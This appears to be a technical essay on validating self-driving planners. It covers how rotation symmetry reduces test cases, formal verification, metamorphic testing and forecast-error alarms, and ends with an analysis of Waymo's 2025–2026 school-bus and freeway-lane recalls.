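The ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. However, the researchers counted theoretical operations, and GATr's software used the hardware less efficiently. They note that two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, which might cancel most of the benefit. Their largest runs were also about a million times smaller than those behind the biggest language models of 2024. To make the best use of extra computation, the ordinary transformer mainly needed longer training, while GATr mainly needed more parameters. By contrast, *Scaling Laws and Symmetry,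 Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025), a study of models that predict forces between atoms, found that the best way to divide extra computation between data and model size was similar with and without equivariance.

Symmetric layers can also reduce accuracy by restricting what a network of a given size can represent. *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation* (2025) proves this for small two-layer networks and shows that, under certain conditions, a larger network can compensate. For symmetry under 90-degree rotations, a network four times as large is enough.

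The direct evidence from driving is weaker than the evidence from these studies. EqDrive reported a minADE of 0.52 metres on the Argoverse dataset, against 0.66 metres for HiVT, and took 1.8 hours to train on one graphics card, against 56.5 hours for HiVT. But EqDrive is only partly symmetric, and the two networks differ in many other ways. PEP also differs from its rivals in many ways besides symmetry. A convincing experiment would train the same planner with and without rotational symmetry, give the version without it plenty of rotated copies of the training scenes, and compare the two in closed loop. Neither PEP nor DriveGATr has been tested this way.

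Augmentation can reduce accuracy. In the image experiments by Hölzl and colleagues, training an ordinary network on rotated copies lowered its accuracy by 7.7 points on average, perhaps because the original photographs were nearly all upright and the network used capacity for orientations that did not appear in the test. Roads run in all directions, so a planner that works in map coordinates is less likely to lose accuracy this way.

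### Safety guarantees

Equivariance guarantees consistency, which is weaker than the safety guarantees Hagedorn and colleagues suggest it can provide. If a plan avoids a collision in one orientation, the plan for the rotated scene avoids it too, as long as the other road users move in the same way relative to the scene. Under the same condition, a planner that hits a cyclist in one orientation will hit the cyclist in every other. PEP's plans, for example, were stable at every angle tested but still collided more often than AD-MLP's.

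The guarantee is also limited to the planner. Cameras may detect a pedestrian less reliably when the car drives towards a low sun, and tyres may grip differently on a slope, so the complete car can behave differently in two directions even if its planner does not. An assessor can reasonably accept the proof as evidence about the planner, provided the angle test confirms it on the finished software.

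## Which test cases symmetry removes and which it leaves

If a planner provably treats a scene and its rotated copy alike, then under certain conditions only one of them needs to be tested. A manufacturer might use this to argue for a much shorter test programme, but most of the tests it removes are ones that few teams would have run.

### From one run to a whole orbit

The orbit of a scene contains every scene that results from rotating and shifting it. Take a closed-loop test that starts from scene x₀. At each step the planner f produces a plan u, and the simulator W turns the current scene and the plan into the next scene. At the end, a pass criterion C gives a verdict on the whole sequence of scenes. One test settles the verdict for the entire orbit if, for every rotation and shift g,

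f(g·x) = g·f(x)

W(g·x, g·u) = g·W(x, u)

C(g·x₀, g·x₁, …) = C(x₀, x₁, …)

Suppose a second run starts from the moved scene g·x₀. Because the planner is equivariant, it returns the moved plan g·f(x₀). The simulator then produces W(g·x₀, g·f(x₀)), which equals g·x₁. Repeating these steps gives g·x₂, g·x₃ and so on, so the second run is a moved copy of the original. The pass criterion does not depend on the move, so both runs get the same verdict.

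This follows from the definition of equivariance, and the test counts below are calculated, not measured. Neither the PEP nor the DriveGATr experiments compared a planner's pass/fail results at different headings.

Each of the conditions can fail while the others hold. Xu, Chen and colleagues tested traffic models without built-in rotation symmetry, which break the condition on the simulator. In such traffic, even an exactly symmetric planner could pass a test facing north and fail it facing east. A pass criterion such as "the car reaches the point (200, 50)" also breaks the argument unless the tester moves that point with the scene. The scene also has to include everything the planner uses, such as the intended route and any earlier plan it keeps in memory.

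The conclusion is slightly weaker if the simulator adds random errors to the positions of road users, because two runs of the same test can then end differently. Symmetry then guarantees only that every test in the orbit has the same probability of passing, and even that requires errors with no preferred compass direction.

### Counting the saving

The cut-in grid had 7,200 combinations of speed, gap, weather and other factors. Adding 36 headings, ten degrees apart, gives 259,200 tests. If all the conditions for symmetry hold, the verdict for each combination is the same at all 36 headings, so one test per combination is enough. Adding 100 positions on the map would give almost 26 million tests, which would still reduce to 7,200.

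Using symmetry to remove heading also reduces the number of pairwise tests. With heading as a parameter, a pairwise set needs at least 36 × 6 = 216 tests, because it has to include every heading with every gap. Without heading, 30 tests were enough.

Symmetry also makes faults easier to find with random tests, because a fault in a symmetric planner appears at every heading. The planner that braked too late collided in 60 of the 7,200 combinations. Without symmetry, such a fault might appear at only one of the 36 headings, which is 60 of 259,200 tests, or 1 in 4,320. A team drawing tests at random would need about 12,940 for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. In a symmetric planner, the fault affects 1 test in 120, and 358 random tests give the same chance.

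The symmetric planner's fault is easier to find, but it is also more harmful until someone finds it. If traffic runs equally in all directions, the symmetric planner will have 36 times as many of these collisions on the road as the planner with a fault at one heading.

### Tests that nobody had planned to run

The saving of 252,000 tests is mostly theoretical, because the original grid had no heading parameter. Scenario descriptions commonly use quantities that don't depend on compass heading, such as lane width, curve radius, and the gap between two vehicles, as in the example of the car behind the truck. A team that runs each cut-in once, at whatever heading the simulated road has, implicitly assumes that heading doesn't matter.

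Building symmetry into the planner turns that assumption into a proved property. An assessor can then check the proof instead of relying on an assumption that nobody wrote down, though the list of 7,200 tests stays the same length.

Many ordinary planners already have the same property because their software moves every scene into an exact ego-centred frame. This works only if the software also moves the obstacle map, as in the proof by Zhou and colleagues. Symmetric network layers alone therefore don't justify a manufacturer's claim to need fewer tests than a competitor whose planner uses such a frame.

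Hagedorn and colleagues object that planners trained on ego-centred data are sensitive to rotations of the input, and that measurement errors could cause such rotations. If an error in the estimated heading turns the scene by 2 degrees, a symmetric network's plan turns by the same amount, and converting the plan back with the same estimate cancels the error. An ordinary network, trained on few scenes turned this way, may produce a different plan. Symmetric layers thus make a planner somewhat more robust to errors in the frame, but this removes no further scenarios from the list.

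Symmetry doesn't reduce the number of random tests either. Bounding the failure rate at 1 in 10,000 still takes 29,956 random encounters without a failure, because the formula for that number doesn't include heading.

Rotated copies of an encounter can't be used to reach the required number of tests if the planner is symmetric, because they add no information. If a team ran 833 encounters at 36 headings each, it would have 29,988 runs, but they would count as only 833 tests and would support a limit on the failure rate of only about 1 in 280.

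### The arrangements that remain

A verdict carries over only when the whole scene moves together.

| Change to the cut-in test | Does the earlier verdict carry over? |
|---|---|
| The whole scene turns by 90 degrees | yes |
| The whole scene moves a kilometre east | yes |
| The gap shrinks from 20 to 15 metres | no |
| The other car is slower, so the gap closes faster | no |
| Both cars drive 20 km/h faster | no |
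| A motorcycle replaces the car that cuts in | no |
| Another car drives alongside and blocks the escape route | no |
| The cut-in happens at a junction with a different shape | no |

Treating rotated and shifted copies of a scene as the same removes only three of the numbers needed to describe it, one for the angle and two for the shift. If each road user needs four numbers (two for position, one for heading and one for speed), the total falls from eight to five for two cars, and from 44 to 41 for eleven road users.

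If the team divides each number into ten steps, the eleven road users have 10⁴⁴ combinations, which the symmetry reduces to 10⁴¹. No team can run a noticeable share of either total. Adding one more road user multiplies the number of combinations by 10,000, which more than cancels the thousandfold reduction from the symmetry.

Forecasting results are consistent with this. QCNet's error doubled on Argoverse 2 even though its forecasts rotate with the scene. That test doesn't isolate the effect of new traffic arrangements, because the datasets also differed in noise and difficulty. It also didn't include a version of QCNet without the symmetry, so we can't tell how much the symmetry helped. BridgeFlow succeeded less often on new obstacle layouts than on rotated tasks, which is cleaner evidence, though it comes from robotics.

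### Where merging cases does save work

The best evidence for a real reduction comes from formal verification, in which software calculates every state that a vehicle could reach instead of running sample tests. *SceneChecker* (Sibai, Li and Mitra, 2020) describes such a tool for a car or drone that follows straight segments between waypoints, past fixed obstacles. For each segment, a conventional tool calculates a region containing all the vehicle's possible paths, then checks that the region touches no obstacle. This takes a long time for a plan with hundreds of segments.

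SceneChecker moves every segment into a standard position, with its end at the origin and its start on the negative horizontal axis. Segments of equal length then coincide, and the tool treats them as one. It moves the obstacles near each original segment along with it, so the merged segment has the obstacles from all of them. If the vehicle's region avoids all of these obstacles, every original segment is safe.

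Merging can cause false alarms. The merged segment combines the starting states and obstacles of several original segments, so a path from one original may seem to hit an obstacle from another. When this happens, SceneChecker splits the merged segment and tries again. In one example, it merged the six segments of a car's plan into two. The check failed, so SceneChecker split one of the two, and the resulting three segments passed.

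SceneChecker was on average 14 times as fast as two existing verification tools, although it used those tools for its calculations. Sibai and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 20 times. In some scenarios, one of the existing tools had not finished after two hours, whereas SceneChecker took as little as 12 minutes.

Using more symmetry did not always make the check faster. In one scenario for a drone with a neural-network controller, merging segments under shifts alone left seven segments, and none needed splitting. Allowing rotations as well left only one, but the tool then had to split it repeatedly into five, and the whole check took longer. In another scenario, allowing rotations shortened the check from about 17 minutes to 13.

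These savings depend on known equations of motion. SceneChecker doesn't check the symmetry itself, so the user has to show that the equations have it. This is easy for a simple car model, whose velocity is (v cos θ, v sin θ), where v is the speed and θ the heading. Turning the scene by α changes θ to θ + α, which turns the velocity by α too. If the vehicle is a black box, the user can only sample its behaviour, which can't prove the symmetry. The researchers also had to make their neural-network controllers rotation-symmetric.

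SceneChecker's vehicle follows its segment regardless of what is nearby, so segments of equal length produce the same motion. A learned planner, however, responds to nearby road users, so symmetry can merge two traffic scenes only if all their relative positions, speeds and road shapes match, which will hardly ever happen in recorded traffic. Sibai and colleagues leave moving obstacles and interacting vehicles to future work. A team could more plausibly use such a tool on the controller that follows the chosen path, where the equations are known and the same short manoeuvres recur.

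### When the imposed symmetry does not fit

A network can have a symmetry that the task lacks. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the possibilities by comparing an input x with its transformed copy g·x. Let r(x) be the right answer for x.

| Type | Condition | Example: turning a digit upside down |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | g·x occurs in use, and r(g·x) = g·r(x) | 0 is still 0 |
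| Incorrect | g·x occurs in use, but r(g·x) ≠ g·r(x) | 6 becomes 9 |
| Extrinsic | g·x never occurs in use | an upside-down 4 is not a digit |

As the digits show, one task can contain all of these types.

Incorrect equivariance sets a lower bound on the error. When an input and its transformed copy have different true labels, a network that must give both the same label can at best choose the more common one and get the other wrong. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested this on printed digits with a network symmetric under quarter turns and mirror images. It recognised only 63 per cent of the sixes, while an ordinary network recognised 95 per cent.

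Extrinsic equivariance doesn't force a network to give wrong answers, since the transformed inputs never occur, and it can even help. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, Wang, Park and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate how far a group of toy ducks had turned between two pictures. They altered the pictures in several ways, such as tilting the camera. Rotating a tilted picture isn't the same as rotating the ducks, and it produces pictures that never occur in the data. The symmetric network was still more accurate than the ordinary one, especially with little training data. When the researchers instead reversed the sign of the right answer in half of the arrangements, the symmetry became incorrect, and the symmetric network could reach at most 62.5 per cent accuracy.

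Four points are enough to show how extrinsic equivariance can do harm. Wang, Zhu and colleagues consider points with three coordinates and two possible labels. The following values fit their description:

| Point | Label |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | plus |
| (1, 1, 1) | plus |
| (1, 0, −1) | minus |
| (0, 1, −1) | minus |

A linear classifier, which separates the labels with a flat plane, gets all four points right by checking whether the third coordinate is positive. Suppose the classifier must also give the same answer when the third coordinate changes sign. This requirement doesn't conflict with any label, because none of the flipped points, such as (0, 0, −1), is in the data. But a linear classifier can meet it only by ignoring the third coordinate. The plus points then lie at opposite corners of a square and the minus points at the other two, so no straight line separates them and the classifier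 gets at most three of the four right.

A larger network could separate the corners with a curved boundary, so the symmetry makes the task harder but not impossible. Symmetry also made the task harder in a robot experiment that is closer to driving. A robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, and the two sides of the table differed only in having slightly different shades of grey. A network with mirror symmetry succeeded in 71.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 99.5 per cent for an ordinary network.

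### Left and right are not interchangeable

Rotation symmetry fits most driving tasks, but mirror symmetry conflicts with the keep-right rule. DriveGATr therefore excludes mirror symmetry, while EqMotion-style layers include it.

The algebra for PEP's route attraction confirms this. Let G hold the ego vehicle's points and L the route's points, one per row, and let M be the matrix that changes (x, y) to (−x, y). Mirroring the input gives

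GM + W(LM − GM) = (G + W(L − G))M

which is the mirrored output. As with rotations, the order of W and M makes no difference.

EqMotion's non-linear step also commutes with mirroring, because it uses only dot products and the directions of two vectors. For q = (3, 4) and k = (0, −1), the step returns (3, 0). For the mirrored vectors, (−3, 4) and (0, −1), it returns (−3, 0), the mirror image of the first result. The remaining inputs are speeds, distances and angles between successive movements, which mirroring leaves unchanged. Giving left and right turns opposite signs would break the symmetry, so a team has to check its own code. Xu, Tan and colleagues state their theorem for a "rotation (or reflection) matrix", but the set they name, SO(n), contains only rotations.

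Mirror symmetry will often do no direct harm. In a country that drives on the right, the mirror image of a normal street has traffic on the left. If the input includes lane directions, the planner never encounters that mirrored scene there, so the symmetry is extrinsic. It might even help a planner trained in Las Vegas to drive in Singapore, though none of these studies tested that.

A mirror-symmetric planner cannot follow a rule that treats left and right differently unless something in its input marks the proper side. In many European countries, a driver at an unmarked junction must give way to traffic from the right. On narrow streets without lane markings, a car approaching from the right is the mirror image of one approaching from the left. The ego vehicle should wait for the car from the right and go ahead of the car from the left, but a mirror-symmetric planner has to choose the same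 speed in both cases. If both cases are equally common, it chooses wrongly at least half the time.

A test of a cut-in from the left can't replace one from the right, even if the network is exactly mirror-symmetric. One side may have a hard shoulder and the other faster traffic, and the traffic rules treat the two sides differently.

### Sun, slopes and maps

Rotation symmetry also fails when something in the environment keeps its direction while the road and traffic turn.

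The clearest case is a slope, where reversing the direction of travel can change the result. In the cut-in with a 20-metre gap and a relative speed of 40 km/h, the late-braking car needed 4.3 m/s², and tyres in heavy rain could deliver 5. On a 10 per cent gradient, which is steep for a motorway, gravity takes away about 1 m/s² of braking downhill and adds about 1 uphill. The car then has only about 4 m/s² available downhill, so it collides, but it has almost 6 uphill and stops closing in time.

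Sun glare works in a similar way. A camera fixed to the car turns with it, so on an overcast day the picture doesn't depend on the compass direction. But with a low sun in the west, a westbound car may fail to detect a pedestrian whom an eastbound car would see. The planner then receives a different list of road users, so its symmetry doesn't guarantee the same behavior in both directions.

The team could restore the symmetry by treating the sun as part of the scene and rotating it with everything else. But the angle between the car and the sun then becomes a separate parameter. If the team tests 36 values of that angle, the grid again has 259,200 tests. The same applies to the direction of a slope or a strong side wind.

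The team can run fewer tests by testing each effect in the part of the car it affects. Glare affects perception, so the team can test detection at many sun angles without repeating every cut-in at each one. Slopes affect braking, which the team can measure separately and include in the simulator. It then needs only a modest number of tests of the complete car to check that the parts work together.

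Map errors break the shift symmetry because they vary by location. A stored lane boundary may be half a metre off at one junction and accurate at the next. The planner can therefore receive different inputs at two junctions with identical layouts, so passing a test at one is weak evidence that it would pass at the other until someone has checked both maps.

### Testing planners that lack the proof

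If a planner has no built-in symmetry or exact frame, the team can test whether it behaves symmetrically. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. It suits programs whose correct output nobody can state in advance, because it checks only how two outputs relate. For a planner, rotating the scene should rotate the plan. The test that rotated PEP's input through 359 angles was a metamorphic test.

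The comparison is harder when the program gives a different answer each time it runs. Spieker, Belmecheri and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing*, developed a criterion for this case and tried it on YNet, which forecasts the paths of pedestrians filmed from above. Each forecast is a random sample of 20 possible paths. They mirrored or rescaled the scene and made a new forecast, then transformed the original forecast in the same way and compared the two.

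They compared sets of 20 paths using the Wasserstein distance, which pairs each path in one set with a path in the other so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. They first ran the original scene eight times and measured the distances between the forecasts to see how much YNet varies when the scene stays the same. A transformed forecast violated the relation if its distance from the originals differed significantly from that normal variation (p ≤ 0.05).

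Suppose forecasts of the unchanged scene differ from one another by 1.0 metre on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. A mirrored forecast 1.3 metres from the original is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which could easily be chance. One 1.5 metres away is 2.5 standard deviations above, which counts as a violation under the criterion.

| Change to the scene | Violations, 4.8-second forecasts | Violations, 30-second forecasts |
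|---|---|---|
| Mirrored vertically | 61.0% | 33.6% |
| Mirrored horizontally | 61.9% | 33.6% |
| Rescaled | 71.1% | 44.1% |

A perfectly symmetric forecaster should produce violations in roughly 5 per cent of comparisons, so YNet is far from symmetric. Checking only the error of the closest path would have missed much of this. Mirroring significantly changed that error in only about 27 per cent of the short forecasts, probably because one good path can remain while the other 19 change.

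The criterion measures a change against the program's own randomness, so it doesn't show how dangerous the change is. A large change can go undetected in an erratic forecaster, which may partly explain the lower rates in the 30-second forecasts. A forecaster that hardly varies can fail over a harmless shift of a few centimetres. If a planner always returns the same plan, the standard deviation is zero and the criterion doesn't work. The team then needs a limit in metres, based on how much room the car has. It should also apply that limit to complete closed-loop runs, because a small difference between two plans can grow.

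Passing the rotation checks is necessary for symmetry but doesn't prove it. If 29,956 random pairs of scene and rotation produce no violation, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 such pair in 10,000 would. These checks take little compute when each needs only two calls to the planner and no simulated drive. But passing them doesn't justify running every cut-in at a single heading, because a rare violation could occur in a dangerous scene.

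As a simple precaution, a team can give each of the 7,200 cut-ins a random heading, so that each of the 36 headings comes up about 200 times. This adds no runs, and the team loses nothing if the planner is symmetric. Suppose the late-braking fault exists at only one heading. A team that runs the whole grid at one fixed heading has a 3 per cent chance of picking the faulty one. With random headings, the chance of at least one collision is 82 per cent.

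### Accepting a reduced test set

An assessor can accept one test in place of its rotated and shifted copies if the manufacturer meets the following conditions:

- The claim covers only rotations and shifts of the complete scene, including the route and anything the planner remembers. Left and right versions stay on the list as separate tests.
- The proof covers every step from the planner's input to its final choice. For an ordinary network, the manufacturer shows that the ego-centred frame is exact enough.
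- The released software passes a rotation test within a stated tolerance, and the manufacturer repeats the test after every update.
- The simulator gives the same verdicts when the manufacturer runs a sample of closed-loop tests at several headings, with random disturbances that turn with the scene.
- No pass criterion contains a compass direction or a fixed map coordinate.
- The manufacturer compares the reduced list with the tests it would otherwise have run, not with a list that it enlarged by adding headings.
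- Gaps, speeds, road shapes, types of road user and numbers of road users keep their full ranges.
- Separate tests cover sun angle, slope, wind and map errors, and some of them use the complete car.
- Rotated copies of one encounter count as a single test in any statistical claim.
- The remaining tests run at random headings.
- If one test fails, the manufacturer treats every rotated and shifted copy of it as failed too.

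## Finding gaps after release and testing the repair

Some traffic situations will first appear on the road, however carefully a team chooses its tests. The new UN rules require manufacturers to monitor for such cases and report them. The car's software can do some of this monitoring by detecting when forecasts start to go wrong. The company's engineers study incidents from the whole fleet, repair the software and test the repair.

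### Adding up forecast errors

The car can check a forecast soon after making it. If the forecaster predicted where a cyclist would be in one second, the car has to wait only one second to measure the error. A single large error may be chance, but several in a row suggest that the traffic is unlike the training data. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total S of this evidence:

new S = max(0, old S + ln(g(e) / f(e)))

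Here e is the latest error, f(e) is the probability density of such an error in familiar traffic, and g(e) is its density in unfamiliar traffic. Errors more typical of unfamiliar traffic raise the total, S, and the others lower it. S never falls below zero, so an hour of good forecasts can't offset errors that come later. The car raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold.

Suppose errors average 1 metre in familiar traffic and 2 metres in unfamiliar traffic, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The logarithm then simplifies to 4(e − 1.5). With a threshold of 5, five steps might look like this:

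| Step | Error | Added to the total | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 m | −2.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 m | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 m | −0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.1 m | +2.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.3 m | +3.2 | 5.6 (alarm) |

The last two errors trigger the alarm together, though neither would have done so alone.

### Places where large errors are normal

A single pair of curves doesn't suit a whole journey. Errors of 2 metres may be normal at a busy junction, where the test above would raise a false alarm within about three steps. Guo and Su (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found two levels of error in three datasets of recorded traffic. The higher level accounted for 6 to 42 per cent of the errors, depending on the dataset and the forecaster. Errors mostly stayed at the lower level on motorways but often switched between levels at city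 junctions. Neither the number of road users nor their speed reliably showed when the errors had switched.

Their version of the test uses the size of the latest error to estimate which level applies, then compares the error with what is normal at that level. It keeps a separate total and threshold for each level. They compared it with the single-level test on simulated data, using 5,000 runs for each of four switching patterns.

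| How the error level changes | Delay, one level | Delay, two levels | Steps between false alarms, one level | Steps between false alarms, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 12.3 steps | 11.8 steps | 2,800 | 3,000 |
| Depends on the previous level | 18.7 | 11.2 | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| Follows no fixed rule | 17.2 | 12.0 | 1,350 | 2,450 |
| At random at every step | 13.8 | 12.9 | 1,800 | 2,600 |

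The gains were largest in the second and third rows, which Guo and Su consider closest to real driving. The paper reports a 14.6 per cent shorter delay for random switching, but the reduction calculated from its figures is 6.5 per cent.

Even the better test would raise too many false alarms for use on the road. At ten steps a second, one false alarm every 2,200 steps means each car would raise one about every 3.7 minutes. A fleet of 4,488 cars, the number in Waymo's latest recalls, would raise about 1,200 a minute if all of them were driving at once.

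A team would need a higher threshold to make false alarms rarer. As the threshold rises, the time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to the threshold. Going from one false alarm in four minutes to one in 100 hours means raising the threshold by about ln(1,600), or 7.4. In the five-step example, unfamiliar traffic adds an average of 2 to the total at each step, so the alarm would come about four steps later. But if unfamiliar traffic raises the average error only from 1 to 1.3 metres, the total in a test tuned to that change rises by just 0.18 per step, and the higher threshold delays the alarm by about 41 steps, or four seconds. The disturbances in Guo and Su's motorway data were about this small, raising average errors by 27 to 30 per cent. Real false alarms will also be more frequent than calculated here, because successive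 errors tend to involve the same road users and so are not independent.

The test also requires some assumption about the errors that occur in unfamiliar traffic. In a separate experiment, the delay was 8.2 steps when the test used the exact error distribution and 12.4 steps when it used only the assumption that errors would rise by a set amount. The false-alarm rate was near 3.5 per cent in both cases. By the paper's definition, that is one false alarm in about 29 steps, so this experiment must have used a much more sensitive setting than the first or counted false alarms differently.

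Guo and Su created the unfamiliar traffic by altering recorded paths from a known moment, choosing the changes that most harmed the forecasts. Knowing when the change began makes the delay easy to measure, but traffic in a new city may look quite different from these altered paths. The method can also miss a failure because it infers the level from the same error it is testing. A forecaster that becomes as inaccurate on an empty motorway as it normally is in a busy city may seem only to have switched to the higher level.

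### When the alarm comes too late

A confident wrong forecast can cause a crash before the errors add up enough to trigger the alarm. Suppose the forecaster gives a 95 per cent probability to an oncoming car driving straight on at a crossroads, but the car turns left across the ego vehicle's path, at 8 metres per second on a curve with a 10-metre radius. After half a second it is only 0.8 metres from its predicted position, which is a normal error. With the numbers from the five-step example, the alarm comes after 0.9 seconds. By then the other car has moved about 2.5 metres sideways, and an ego vehicle travelling at 50 km/h has covered 12.5 metres.

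The forecaster will probably have detected the turn by then too, so the alarm adds little. Watching for low-probability forecasts wouldn't help either, since this one had a high probability. CUSUM is better at detecting lasting changes, such as a misaligned sensor or a city with different driving customs.

Some failures involve no forecasting error. For example, when a car drives between traffic cones into a closed lane, its forecasts of the surrounding vehicles may be accurate.

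### What the car can do after an alarm

Guo and Su leave the question of how to respond to an alarm to future work. The mildest response is to slow down and leave a larger gap. The planner can also stop relying on the forecasts and allow for any movement that nearby road users could physically make, although in dense traffic this may leave it with no path it can take. If neither is enough, the car can ask a person for help or stop.

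Remote agents can give self-driving cars wrong answers. According to School Bus Fleet, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, examined a case in which a Waymo car asked a remote agent, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* describes what appears to be the same case, from January 2026. The car had stopped behind the bus but drove past it after the agent answered incorrectly.

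Stopping can also cause harm, especially when many cars meet the same unfamiliar condition at once. In December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across San Francisco. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine *Fast Company*, reports that Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day. Remote staff could not keep up with the requests, one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and crews had to remove about 60 cars by hand. A team therefore has to test the fallback for a whole fleet as well as for a single car.

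### Waymo's recalls

Incidents after release become public mainly through recalls. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that the manufacturer must do so even if it has already repaired every car. A recall of self-driving software is therefore a legal notice and does not necessarily take any cars off the road.

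| Recall filed | Problem | Vehicles | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers | 1,212 | complete before filing |
| December 2025 | Cars moved off while a school bus was still stopped | 3,067 | complete on 17 November 2025, now under review |
| May 2026 | A car slowed but did not stop for a flooded road | 3,791 | only interim limits at filing |
| June 2026 | Cars entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | complete by 29 June 2026 |
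| November 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | no final repair by 30 November 2026 |
| November 2026 | A car ignored an officer's signal to stop after losing sight of the officer | 4,488 | complete on 6 November 2026 |

The school-bus and freeway recalls are the most useful for judging repairs, because incidents continued after both.

### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is extended. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described how its cars broke this rule. The software had long included a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, when the car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes judged that it was blocking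 the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

The fault appeared only when the old feature was combined with the new prediction method. The feature had not caused this behaviour with the old method, and the new method could have done well in any test of its forecasts alone.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. In October its engineers noticed that these events had become more frequent and found the fault. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October after media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo installed the repair between 5 and 17 November. By then the company had received 12 citations for this behaviour, but no car had hit anyone.

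CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports another violation on 1 December in Austin, Texas. According to Education Week (2026), the Austin school district had documented 23 incidents, some after the recall, by the time the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January 2026.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a repair was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA said it did so because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA is keeping the incident total confidential and that a query is not a finding that the repair failed.

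Most of the incidents happened after the repair, but they may still have become less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the repair was complete, and the period after that was almost a year. If 20 incidents happened in the first two months and 30 in the next twelve, 60 per cent would have come after the repair, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to 2.5. The later incidents may also have had different causes, such as a wrong answer from a remote agent, which the update did not address.

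Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This can be true even if most incidents came after the November repair, since they may have happened during the winter. The absence of citations would also be fairly strong evidence of improvement. The 12 earlier citations came at a rate of about 1.6 a week. If that rate had fallen by nine tenths, Waymo should still have received about three citations in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November, and the chance of none would be only about 4 per cent. This calculation assumes that schools and police issued citations as readily as before. It also doesn't show how much of any improvement came from the November repair rather than later changes.

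### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars got information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed freeway lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

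Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be inside one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and Waymo added Austin's freeways to the service in September.

The next failures came that autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Báo Mới's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese account of the filings, adds that cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles marked the closures in the first eight incidents.

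California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department cited two recent events: three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and a car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in such a "traffic break", a patrol car with flashing lights weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can overtake. The department says the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

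Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service nationwide. It had offered the service in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 19 November it filed the second freeway recall (26E086) for 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on the final repair at the end of the month.

### Causes that remain unknown

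The field for the cause of the defect is blank in both the school-bus filing and the June freeway filing, and Waymo does not state in either whether the faulty component was a learned network or hand-written code. Changing "the method for predicting the intended behavior of other agents" could mean changing either one. The excessive priority given to other freeway hazards could come from a trained network or from a number that an engineer chose.

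Neither filing lists the scenarios Waymo tested before the release. The school-bus filing mentions "successful validation" of the update but doesn't describe how Waymo validated it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Waymo had no tests with closed lanes, had too few variations of them, or ran them in a simulator that made them too easy. Each problem would require a different change to its test programme. Press accounts of the November filings don't settle the question either. The incidents show gaps in validation, but not that a learned planner failed because a scene was out of distribution.

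### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes Waymo describing the recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". The company reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents, and says that overall it has 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. After the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, cited twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*.

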